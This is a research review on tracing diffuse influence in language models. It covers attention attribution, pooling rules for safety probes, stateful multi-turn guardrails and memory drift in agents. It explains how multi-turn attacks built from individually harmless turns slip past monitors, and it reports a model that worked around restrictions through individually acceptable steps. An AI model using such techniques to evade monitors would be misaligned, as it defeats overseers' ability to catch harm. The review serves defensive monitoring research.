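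The method explains the score of each token, but a token's weight also depends on the scores of all the others. A head calculates the weight by dividing *e*<sup>score</sup> for that token by the sum of *e*<sup>score</sup> over every token it can attend to. Suppose an instruction has a score of 5 and all the other tokens have a score of 0. Among 100 other tokens, the instruction gets a weight of 0.60. Among 10,000, it gets 0.015, even though its score and the explanation of that score haven't changed.

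This kind of competition may partly explain why a safety instruction weakens as unrelated text accumulates after it, as Lowet and Kurzeja found. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they cannot automatically find the competing effects that matter. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* reports that tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token are still lacking, and proposes splitting the scores into a few interpretable components.

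### Tracing attention over longer inputs

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) reports that many circuit studies leave prompts of more than 100 tokens to future work. One reason is that storing every attention weight for a context of 100,000 tokens can take terabytes of memory. The paper also warns that useful signals become more diffuse in longer contexts.

The Stream algorithm divides the text into blocks, often 32 tokens long. For each block, it searches the earlier text by repeatedly splitting it into smaller sections and keeping the *k* sections with the highest scores. It then finds the smallest *k* with which the model still produces two consecutive tokens of its original output.

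Rosser and colleagues tested Stream on two small models. Stream removed 97% to 99% of the attention links in reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens written by a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the other test, Gemma 3 1B had to find a "needle", a fact hidden in unrelated text, in contexts of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. Stream removed 90% to 96% of the links and kept a visible path from the needle to the answer.

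These percentages count links and don't measure their combined effect. Stream scores a pair of blocks by the strongest match between any two of the tokens it compares, so a pair with one strong match ranks above a pair with 32 moderate ones. Checking that the model produces the same two tokens is also a weak test. Rosser and colleagues report that once two tokens matched, the model usually reproduced the whole output, but the test could still miss a diffuse shift in the probabilities. They make no causal claims for the method, which covers only attention.

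Stream could still help detect a diffuse influence if researchers made it preserve the log-odds of a behaviour. They could increase *k* until the log-odds returned to nearly their original value. If three blocks were enough, the influence could be concentrated, whereas needing hundreds would suggest that it was spread out. Rosser and colleagues did something similar for a needle hidden in 1,000 tokens. The model failed to find the needle with *k* = 3 but found it with *k* = 6, and comparing the two sets of links showed two routes from the needle to the answer.

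In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) study the shape of each head's whole attention pattern instead of its strongest links. They treat the pattern as an image and train a vision model to fill in hidden parts of it. They use the logarithm of the attention weights so that a few very large ones don't dominate, which also makes faint, widespread attention easier to see.

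One system learned from 72 million patterns from StarCoder2, a family of coding models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. From the patterns alone, it predicted with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, whether a model's completion of Java code would be correct. Turning off selected attention heads raised the coding model's accuracy by up to 13.6%, but turning off too many made performance collapse.

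The system can suggest which heads deserve closer study, but not which passages caused an answer. Katzy and colleagues also cut every context to 256 tokens, so they have not tested it on contexts long enough for a diffuse influence to build up.

### Heads that synthesise instead of copying

Some attention heads specialise in finding information in the context. Researchers usually identify these retrieval heads by checking whether the token a head attends to is the token the model generates next. This works when the model copies from the context but fails when it has to infer the answer. For example, if a passage says that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower and the model must work out that the answer is Yuki, a head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" and output information that favours "Yuki".

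Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score heads by what they write. For an answer token *y*, the contribution of position *j* through one head is

φ<sub>*j*</sub> = α<sub>*j*</sub> × *u*<sub>*y*</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>*O*</sub>*v*<sub>*j*</sub>

where *u*<sub>*y*</sub> is the direction that makes *y* more likely. In their illustration, a head with an attention weight of 0.30 contributes almost nothing to the answer, while one with a weight of 0.08 contributes 1.3.

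The method was tested on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using questions about a fact hidden in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads by replacing part of their input with an average reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the strongest copying-based method reduced it to 0.292. Simple arithmetic and recall of facts learned in training were largely unaffected, so the heads seem to be specific to using the context. On MuSiQue, where questions combine facts from several paragraphs, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08.

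The formula for φ suits diffuse influence because it gives each position a contribution that can be added to the others. But the final score subtracts the average contribution of tokens outside the needle, scaled to the needle's length. Suppose a needle of 10 tokens contributes 1.0 in total, and the other 4,990 tokens contribute 0.001 each, or 4.99 in total. The method subtracts only 0.01 (10 × 0.001) and gives the head a score of 0.99, which hardly reflects the rest of the context, even though it contributed about five times as much as the needle. If every token contributed equally, the score would be zero.

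Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may miss heads that do "more diffuse contextual integration". They also found heads that favoured the correct answer mostly because of text outside the needle. Disabling these heads left performance near normal, as expected when the needle contains the answer. Repeating the test on a context with a hundred weak examples would show whether such heads matter for diffuse influence. Researchers could then add up φ over all positions and report how many positions supplied half the total. This would count only each head's direct effect on the answer, not effects that pass through later layers.

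### Does sparse attention reveal the original computation?

Another approach is to train the model so that it has fewer connections to trace. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give every attention link a switch that can set the link to exactly zero. They then train the model to use as few links as possible while keeping its average prediction error below a set limit.

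They applied this to GPT-2 with sequences of 64 tokens and to OLMo-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, with sequences of 512. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo kept 0.44%. The target average error was 3.50 for GPT-2, compared with 3.48 originally, and 2.29 for OLMo, compared with 2.25.

The circuits became much smaller. In a copying task, explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer took 61 heads before the training and 9 after. Across several tasks in both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. In attribution graphs for GPT-2, they needed about 16 times fewer pairs of tokens to account for 90% of the effect along each connection.

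There are good reasons to think the sparse model reveals something about the original. Training starts from the original weights, and an additional penalty keeps the two models' predictions close. The sparse OLMo largely kept its performance on standard tests. In the copying task, the remaining heads showed a pattern that earlier research had linked to copying. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the circuit matched findings by Kamath and colleagues about how a different model handles opposites. On this view, most of the removed links were redundant, and training made an existing mechanism easier to see.

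However, the training changes the weights, and Draye and colleagues describe the model as reorganising its connections. Their toy example shows that similar behaviour can come from different computations. Two small models learned to add two-digit numbers correctly. The ordinary model spread information across all the tokens, while the model trained with a penalty on links attended to the matching digits and, when necessary, the carried digit. The second model's circuit is easy to understand, but it doesn't explain how the first model adds.

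This objection is especially serious for diffuse influence, because the training penalises the widely spread attention that could produce it. In the sparse GPT-2, a head uses far fewer than one link per token on average, so most heads could not combine a hundred examples directly. The model might instead pass the evidence from one example to the next, or stop using some of it. Lost evidence might be hard to detect from the average error. If 1% of tokens depended on diffuse influence, their error could rise by 4 while the overall average rose by only 0.04, the difference allowed for OLMo.

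Stream avoids part of this problem because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It shows that a small set of the original links is enough to produce the output, but the full model may have relied on others. In models that normally run with sparse attention, however, the selected links are the real computation, and a token that a head doesn't select contributes nothing directly through that head. In three of the four layers examined in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, the selected tokens accounted for 94.9% to 98.0% of the attention that a dense version would have given to all tokens. Those figures come from a needle-in-a-haystack test, where a few tokens should get most of the attention.

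Researchers could test whether findings about a sparse model apply to the original by giving both models the same contexts, with increasing numbers of weak examples. If both models changed their behaviour after about the same number of examples, and responded alike when researchers removed the same groups of examples, the sparse circuit would be useful evidence about the original model. The contexts would need to be much longer than the 512 tokens used so far.

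## Which monitors notice influence that no single passage reveals?

A monitor can detect an influence without identifying the passages that caused it. If a hundred passages each shift a model's activations slightly, a monitor that averages activations across all the passages may detect the combined shift even though no passage stands out. Many monitors instead pick out the most suspicious passage, because harmful requests are often concentrated in one place and an average over a long prompt can hide them. Researchers have tested both approaches mainly on conversations with at least one openly harmful passage, so it is unclear which monitors would detect an influence that no single passage reveals.

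### Pooling rules

Let *z*<sub>*j*</sub> be the score that a probe gives to token *j* in a text of *n* tokens. In simplified form, the main rules for pooling these scores are:

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *z*<sub>*j*</sub> |
| Maximum | The largest *z*<sub>*j*</sub> |
| Moving average | The largest *m*<sub>*j*</sub>, where *m*<sub>*j*</sub> = α*z*<sub>*j*</sub> + (1 − α)*m*<sub>*j*−1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> = 0 |
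| Attention | Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a*<sub>*j*</sub>*z*<sub>*j*</sub>, where *a*<sub>*j*</sub> = *e*<sup>*s*<sub>*j*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *e*<sup>*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> |
| Rolling window | The largest value of (*z*<sub>*t*−*w*+1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>*t*</sub>) / *w* |

In attention pooling, the probe learns a second score, *s*<sub>*j*</sub>, that sets each token's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A rolling window averages the scores of *w* neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps the highest average.

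In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set α, the weight of the newest token in the moving average, to 0.5, so a token ten places back has a weight below 0.1%. With that setting, the rule behaves much more like a maximum than like a mean of the whole text.

### Dense and sparse signals

Suppose the 10,000 tokens in a harmless text have independent scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score then has a standard error of 1/√10,000, or 0.01, and the highest score is typically about 3.85.

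Raising every score by 0.05 moves the mean by five standard errors but raises the maximum only to about 3.90, a change much smaller than the maximum's usual variation between texts. Setting a single token's score to 8 more than doubles the maximum but moves the mean by 0.0008, less than a tenth of a standard error.

The table shows how often each rule would detect a change if we set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts.

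| Change to the scores | Mean | Maximum | Rolling window of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token raised by 0.05 | 99.6% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Ten neighbouring tokens raised by 2 | 1.7% | 4% | 95% |
| One token set to 8 | 1.2% | 100% | 5% |

Statisticians call a signal dense if it is spread over most of the measurements and sparse if it is confined to a few. The mean suits dense signals and the maximum suits the sparsest ones. A rolling window finds short passages that the other two miss, but it is nearly as bad as the maximum at detecting a small shift across the whole text.

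Longer texts make small shifts easier to detect with the mean, but they also increase false alarms from the maximum if its threshold stays fixed. With a million tokens, a shift of 0.005 would move the mean by five standard errors. The maximum would have a hundred times as many chances to produce a high score by accident as it would with 10,000 tokens, so a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts at the shorter length would flag 63% at the longer one.

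Real token scores are correlated, which makes dense signals harder to detect than in this example. If the scores came in runs of 100 identical values, the 10,000 tokens would provide only 100 independent measurements. The standard error of the mean would be 0.1, and a shift of 0.05 would be half a standard error.

Texts also differ in subject and style. If the average scores of harmless texts had a standard deviation of 0.1, the same shift would be hard to see however long the text was. Comparing a conversation with its own beginning, or with a harmless conversation on the same subject, would remove some of that variation.

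### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes without very long prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts filled with code, each with one harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

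They also tested the probes on conversations that began with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and became explicitly malicious over several turns. Other conversations in the test developed similarly but stayed harmless. The table gives error rates in per cent for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to classify the same texts.

| Monitor | Long prompts with one harmful request: missed | Long harmless prompts: flagged | Escalating conversations: missed | Harmless look-alikes: flagged |
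|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13 | 0.5 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 | 35.91 | 3.28 |
| Rolling window with attention (selected) | 3.03 | 1.23 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
| Moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 5.41 | 75.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06 | 0.7 | 13.51 | 19.67 |

The mean probe fails on long prompts, as the calculation predicts. A request of 90 tokens makes up one ten-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, so even very high scores on those tokens barely move the average. Attention pooling can have the same problem, because its weights are divided among more tokens in a longer text. In these results, it flagged almost no long prompts and missed most of the attacks, although Kramár and colleagues say that it flags too many long prompts.

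The selected probe takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so distant text cannot dilute the signal from a harmful request. The moving-average probe missed even fewer attacks, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations that resemble attacks. Those conversations discuss security at length, so a probe that keeps the highest value can raise a false alarm at many points.

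These miss rates also depend on each probe's threshold. The researchers chose one threshold per probe using short prompts, penalising false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as misses, and kept it for all the tests. A lower threshold might have made the mean probe look better on the conversations. The look-alike percentages all match whole numbers out of 61, so the difference between 8.20% and 11.48% is probably two conversations.

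Neither test isolates influence that is spread across many passages. The long prompts contained one concentrated request, and the escalating conversations ended in explicit requests, so a monitor could have caught both by recognising a single message. The mean probe's poor results don't show that averaging fails when influence is spread out, and the selected probe's better results don't show that a rolling window would succeed.

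A clean test would use conversations in which every message is acceptable by itself but the whole is harmful. The controls would be harmless conversations with the same length, subject and final message.

Training on long prompts largely solved the dilution problem for attention-pooling probes. A probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long-context attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts, but it cost 22 times as much to train. Similar training on cases where the influence is spread across many passages might also help, if researchers had enough labelled examples.

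### When averaging works better

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes worked better when they combined information from every token. They trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which the model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The best rules for combining tokens were the mean, attention pooling, and a similar rule that weights tokens by their own scores. They think these rules did best because the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole text. The maximum, which uses only the highest-scoring token, came close on one set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have been enough to identify the stakes.

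The texts were also short, which limits dilution. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) puts their average length at about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for conversations about chemical, biological and similar weapons. The result therefore doesn't show that a mean would work on a million-token prompt.

The ranking can reverse when the evidence is in a few tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared the two rules for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. The maximum did better than the mean in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. One wrong name or date can make an answer false, so averaging should do badly on this kind of task.

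Reading only the last token can work better than taking the maximum or mean across tokens. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a probe for rule violations had an average AUROC of 0.952 with the last token, 0.885 with the maximum and 0.853 with the mean of all tokens. Averaging only the response tokens gave 0.932, so much of the mean's disadvantage comes from including the prompt.

A probe on the last token can work well because a model combines information from earlier tokens there, as Bakalova and colleagues found with lists of examples. An influence spread across the text could therefore produce a strong signal at one position. But the signal isn't always strong at the position the probe reads, since probes on the last token did consistently badly in McKenzie and colleagues' tests.

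He et al. tried a compromise between the mean and the maximum. Their probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest windows. They also trained it to avoid isolated high scores on harmless text, which often come from technical words. Its detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate was 35.55% higher than that of strong earlier probes that score text as it arrives.

However, the eight windows can overlap, and eight consecutive ones cover only 23 tokens. The rule requires more evidence than a single word, but that evidence could still come from one sentence. It would also miss most small shifts across a long text because it uses only the top eight windows. He and colleagues report that long, harmless technical discussions still cause false alarms.

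### Reading turn by turn or all at once

Monitors that read text face a similar choice. They can judge each turn separately, read the whole transcript, or update a running score after every turn. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a definition of the case that should separate these designs. Risk has accumulated if the session as a whole breaks a policy and

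max<sub>*i*</sub> *g*(turn *i*) < τ, but max<sub>*i*</sub> *G*(turn *i*, given the earlier turns) ≥ θ

Here *g* scores a turn alone, *G* also takes the earlier turns into account, and τ and θ are the two alarm thresholds. Whether a session meets the definition depends on the scorer, because a more sensitive *g* might flag one of the turns as harmful, and the session would then no longer count.

A monitor that judges each turn separately is also more likely to raise a false alarm in a long conversation. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will flag about half of harmless 14-turn conversations.

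Earlier messages can help a monitor interpret the current one. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested one detector on the current user message alone and on all the user's messages so far. Including the earlier messages reduced the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flagged from 51.22% to 21.95%, and the share of harmful ones it missed from 6.34% to 4.23%. The drop in misses appears to be only three conversations.

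Another monitor usually did worse when it was given the conversation history. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, with and without that history. They set its thresholds to flag 5% of harmless conversations. It missed more attacks with the history in nine of twelve comparisons. In one of these, the share it missed rose from 28.4% to 59.1%.

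*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) compared several monitors on 14,038 conversations. The team's own monitor, developed at the security company Zscaler, turns each message into a vector and then uses attention to relate the messages to one another, and it can also look back at individual words.

| Monitor | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
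|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 63.8% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three judgements | 63.0% | 3.2% |
| Average of the message vectors | 24.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.7% | 5.8% |
| Hu and colleagues' monitor | 7.9% | 2.8% |

Giving Llama the whole conversation made almost no difference, although the prompts for the two versions also differed. Most of the improvement came from training monitors on about 98,600 labelled conversations or from using a stronger general model. Claude had no such training for this task, so the comparison doesn't show that the new design is inherently better at reading long conversations.

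The design itself seems to help, because a monitor that averaged the message vectors missed three times as many harmful conversations after training on the same data. Hu and colleagues say this is because averaging dilutes the few turns that contain strong evidence. Averaging also discards the order of the messages and the relations between them, so the design's advantage might partly come from tracking how a conversation develops.

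These conversations were not long by current standards, averaging 9.3 turns and about 2,000 tokens. The monitor reads at most the last 24 turns and 256 tokens from each, so it would miss anything earlier in a session of several hundred turns. A conversation in the training data counted as harmful if any one reply contained harmful content, so a monitor could again succeed by finding a single bad turn.

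### Carrying a running score

A monitor with a running score does not need to find one bad turn. A common version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *x*<sub>*t*</sub> − *k*)

where *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the score of turn *t* and *k* is the amount that the monitor treats as normal. Suppose *k* is 0.2 and every turn scores 0.3. No turn looks alarming, but the sum grows by 0.1 each time and reaches 1 after ten turns. If every turn scores 0.15 instead, the sum stays at zero however long the conversation lasts.

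The second outcome seems to be common when each message looks innocent. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a monitor of this kind caught 12.11% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 15.1% of harmless conversations. The paper attributes the misses to turns that were polite and looked harmless individually but together built up a harmful framing.

A monitor that adds up scores can find parts that each contribute a little evidence, but it cannot find parts that matter only in combination. In the committee example, adding up votes works when each vote releases $1,000. When several messages are harmful only together, the monitor has to read them together before scoring them.

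*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) shows the same limitation in an audit of mental-health chatbots. Average turn-by-turn scores closely matched scores for whole conversations, but the researchers caution that scores for isolated turns cannot show how earlier messages change the meaning of a later one. The scores could also match closely on average and still have large errors on the rare conversations where earlier messages matter most.

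Mishra and colleagues' monitor combines three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its original topic, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether refusals are becoming less frequent. A small network updates its state after each turn. They tested the monitor on invented sessions of eight user turns, each matched with a harmless session on a similar topic.

The network had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.553 for a rule that used the highest topic-drift score from any turn. GPT-4o-mini, reading the full transcript, ranked every harmful session above every harmless one. At thresholds meant to catch 90% of harmful sessions, the network flagged 0.8% of the harmless ones, the rule flagged 66.7%, and GPT-4o-mini flagged 0%.

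The comparison with the single-turn rule is weaker than it looks, because topic drift is a poor measure of harm. The sessions may also contain patterns that make them easy to separate. A version of the network that received only the drift signal ranked all the sessions correctly, but its scores were so close together that its threshold also flagged every harmless session.

A test on attacks written by people was harder. The running-score network, trained only on invented sessions, had an AUROC of 0.919, and Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. Qwen3Guard, an Alibaba classifier that read the full transcript, reached 0.997. These conversations had only three user turns, so they hardly test accumulation over a long context.

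Zhang and colleagues address the separate problem of where to set the alarm threshold. They take *n* known attacks and choose the least strict threshold that stops at least (*n* + 1)γ of them before the first unsafe reply. With 60 attacks and γ = 0.9, the threshold must stop at least 55. It will then stop a new attack from the same source in time with probability at least γ.

The guarantee covers only missed attacks, so a monitor that stopped every conversation immediately would satisfy it despite the false alarms. It also assumes that new attacks resemble those in the calibration set, and it did not always hold when the researchers tested attack strategies missing from that set. The monitor checks a score after each turn, but that score usually depends on the current turn alone and so doesn't accumulate evidence from earlier turns.

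When set to flag 5% of harmless conversations, the best monitors tested missed between 3.4% and 12.5% of AI-written attacks. They missed 19.8% of human-written attacks on a model with its normal safeguards and 47.2% of those on a model set up to comply more readily. An attack counts as missed if the monitor let at least one unsafe reply through.

### What the monitors cost

Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes used about a millionth of the computation needed by monitors based on language models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

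Developers can combine a probe and a language model in a cascade, where the probe scores every conversation and passes only the uncertain ones to the language model. Kramár and colleagues found that passing 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either monitor alone. They also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

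This saving depends on the probe being uncertain about the cases it would otherwise get wrong. If a diffuse influence leaves the probe confident that a conversation is harmless, that conversation never reaches the language model. Sending the language model a small random sample of the conversations that the probe confidently rates harmless would help estimate how often this happens.

Computing a running score isn't necessarily faster than having a model read the transcript. Mishra and colleagues' signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn session, while Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read a whole transcript of that length. At 128 turns, the signals took 1,743 milliseconds per turn because the program recalculated them over the growing conversation. GPT-4o-mini took one to three seconds per session and cost about $0.0003, or about $300,000 for a billion sessions.

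### What developers report

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. It said parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

OpenAI later reported that an updated version of GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. This figure depends heavily on which conversations OpenAI tested and how long they were.

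OpenAI has since described a problem close to diffuse influence in *Our commitment to community safety*, which says that one message may seem harmless while a pattern across a long conversation suggests something more concerning. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can use in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

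In the same update, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in difficult cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. It did not give the underlying rates. If 50% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, but this does not measure false alarms.

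The problem also arises when a model works alone for hours or days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that an internal model had worked around restrictions through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It did not report miss or false-alarm rates, but it said the first version was deliberately cautious and that it was working to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Because the tests came from known incidents, they show little about whether the safeguards would catch patterns that nobody had noticed yet.

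### What an alarm can explain

An alarm based on the Assistant Axis would show that a model was moving away from its usual manner, but not which messages caused the change.

Some probes can at least show where their scores are high. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring each token before averaging allows the scores to be shown as a heat map of the text. When the signal is sparse, the heat map may show the relevant passage directly.

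With a dense signal, the highest-scoring tokens can be a misleading explanation. In the example where every score rises by 0.05, the ten highest scores would mostly be above 3 even without the shift, because they are the extremes of random variation. Removing them would lower the mean only from 0.050 to about 0.047.

Even an accurate map of where the signal appears does not show where its causes are. One instruction at the start of a conversation, such as a request to play a character, can shift the activations at every later token, so a single sentence can produce a dense signal. Conversely, 144 weak examples might leave most tokens looking normal and produce a strong signal only where the model combines them to choose its answer.

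Comparing the mean and maximum of a monitor's token scores can show how a signal is distributed across the tokens, but not how many passages produced it. To find that out, researchers have to change the context and run the model again. If removing the opening instruction returned the scores to normal, the cause would be that one instruction, even though thousands of tokens had contributed to the alarm.

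## What changes when the influence sits in an agent's stored memory?

Stored memory adds steps between a source and its effect on an agent. By the time a note reaches the model's context, software may have summarised it, merged it with others and deleted the original. Removing the note from the context can correctly show that it changed the agent's behaviour without identifying the dozens of events that produced it. Finding those events requires either a replay of the agent's history or records that some memory systems don't keep.

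### The life of a note

Suppose an assistant books travel for an employee. After one trip it writes, "Took the slower, cheaper train to Leeds. She said it was fine."

When an agent writes a note to memory, the system can still record everything about the note's origin. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence in agents, recommends storing the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the note, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced the note, a confidence level and any later revisions. If the system stores only the note's text, an investigator can later read it but cannot check the evidence for it.

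**Summarising.** The agent then condenses a group of notes before anyone knows which details a future request will depend on. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary that leaves out an allergy. Repeated summarising can also turn a mild preference into a strong one, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates. Unless the system links the summary to the original notes, it keeps only the new wording.

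A memory system may merge summaries that overlap. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that rebuilt each merged guideline's record from a fixed list of fields and dropped everything else without warning, including the number of experiences that supported the guideline. Separately, an early version counted some experiences twice. The developers now compare the total support before and after each merge.

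Systems also differ in how they handle outdated notes. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes one design that deletes them, leaving no trail back to the source, and another, Zep, that keeps them but marks them as invalid.

Retrieval searches the agent's memory for each new request and puts a few matching notes into the context. If the agent does this by calling a search tool, the call appears in the log of its tool calls. But that log doesn't show notes that the surrounding software adds automatically, as Leong (2026) points out in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. Developers can close this gap by logging the software's own searches.

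When an agent uses a stored note, the model receives it as text. A context attribution tool can score that text, but it can't trace the note back into the memory store.

### How fifty mild notes become one confident summary

Suppose the travel assistant writes fifty notes like the one about Leeds.

| Stage | Text | Notes behind it |
|---|---|---|
| One note | "Took the slower, cheaper train to Leeds. She said it was fine." | 1 |
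| Summary of ten notes | "She usually accepts cheaper travel." | 10 |
| Merger of five summaries | "She always wants the cheapest option." | 50 |

The employee now asks for a flight to a conference, and the assistant books the cheapest ticket, which includes a night in an airport, without checking with her. Without memory, the log-odds of this are −3, a probability of 5%. If all fifty notes were in the context and each added 0.1 to the log-odds, the probability would be 88%. The merged summary is more emphatic than the notes, so it might add 7 instead of 5, which would raise the probability to 98%.

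Removing the summary returns the probability to 5%, and the summary alone is enough to produce the booking. An attribution tool that identifies the summary as the cause is correct, and the explanation passes the tests of necessity and sufficiency described earlier. But the fifty trips are not in the context, so no list of its passages could include them. The trips also account for only part of the effect, since 2 of the 7 units came from the summariser's choice of words.

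Deleting one trip and rebuilding the summary would probably produce the same sentence, so every trip would have a leave-one-out score of zero. If the summariser wrote "always" whenever at least thirty notes agreed, each trip would have a degree of responsibility of 1/21. Each note would have added to the effect if the notes themselves had been in the context, but summarising them made each one redundant.

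A support count of 50 would at least show an investigator that the summary has many sources, but the 50 notes may not be independent. Once the assistant has a few notes about cheap trains, it may start booking cheap trains by default and recording each uneventful trip as further evidence. The earlier notes would then have partly caused the later ones.

A summary can also contradict its source. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) gives an example from a simulated household, where an agent had stored the rule that a task ends once an object is beside a lit lamp, although the run it drew the rule from showed otherwise. The agent followed the rule and failed a task it could complete without memory. The paper's system links each lesson to the complete record of the run it came from, so an agent can check the lesson before using it.

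An agent can keep its original records without reading them for every request. Zhu and colleagues' agent reads summaries first and opens the linked originals only when the summaries seem insufficient. On questions about long conversations, its accuracy was 0.851, compared with 0.873 for an agent that always read the originals, and it used 54.1% fewer input tokens. The links show where a summary came from, but not how much each source affected its wording.

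### Agents repeat their past work

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an agent's finished tasks become examples for later ones. One agent wrote code to query health records, another planned routes for a car, and a third identified attacks on networked devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and its own answers to them.

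The researchers compared four rules for adding records. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the initial memory | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add every finished task | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Add tasks that a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Add tasks that match the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

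When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's answer also tended to resemble the old answer, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. The correlation alone is weak evidence that the old answer influenced the new one, because similar tasks often have similar answers anyway. In a more convincing test, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved tasks but replaced its stored answers with correct ones, and its performance immediately improved. When the agent stored everything, the performance gap between the two versions widened over time, which suggests that it was copying errors, storing the copies and copying them again.

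The driving agent retrieved only one record at a time, so the influence on any single decision was concentrated in that record. Over the agent's history, though, the influence could be spread across several records. A bad turn might follow record 1,200, which repeated a mistake from record 700, which had repeated it from record 90. Removing record 1,200 could correct the turn, but the mistake would remain in records 700 and 90.

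Deleting records that had led to poor results raised the health-records agent's accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65% when the researchers judged results against known answers. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%. Deletion therefore helps only if the judge can reliably identify the bad records.

### When experience makes an agent less safe

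Stored experience can weaken an agent's safeguards even when it comes from harmless tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B complete three rounds of ordinary software repairs and condense what it had learned into strategies. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 54.4% of the requests with the strategies in its context and 99.4% without them.

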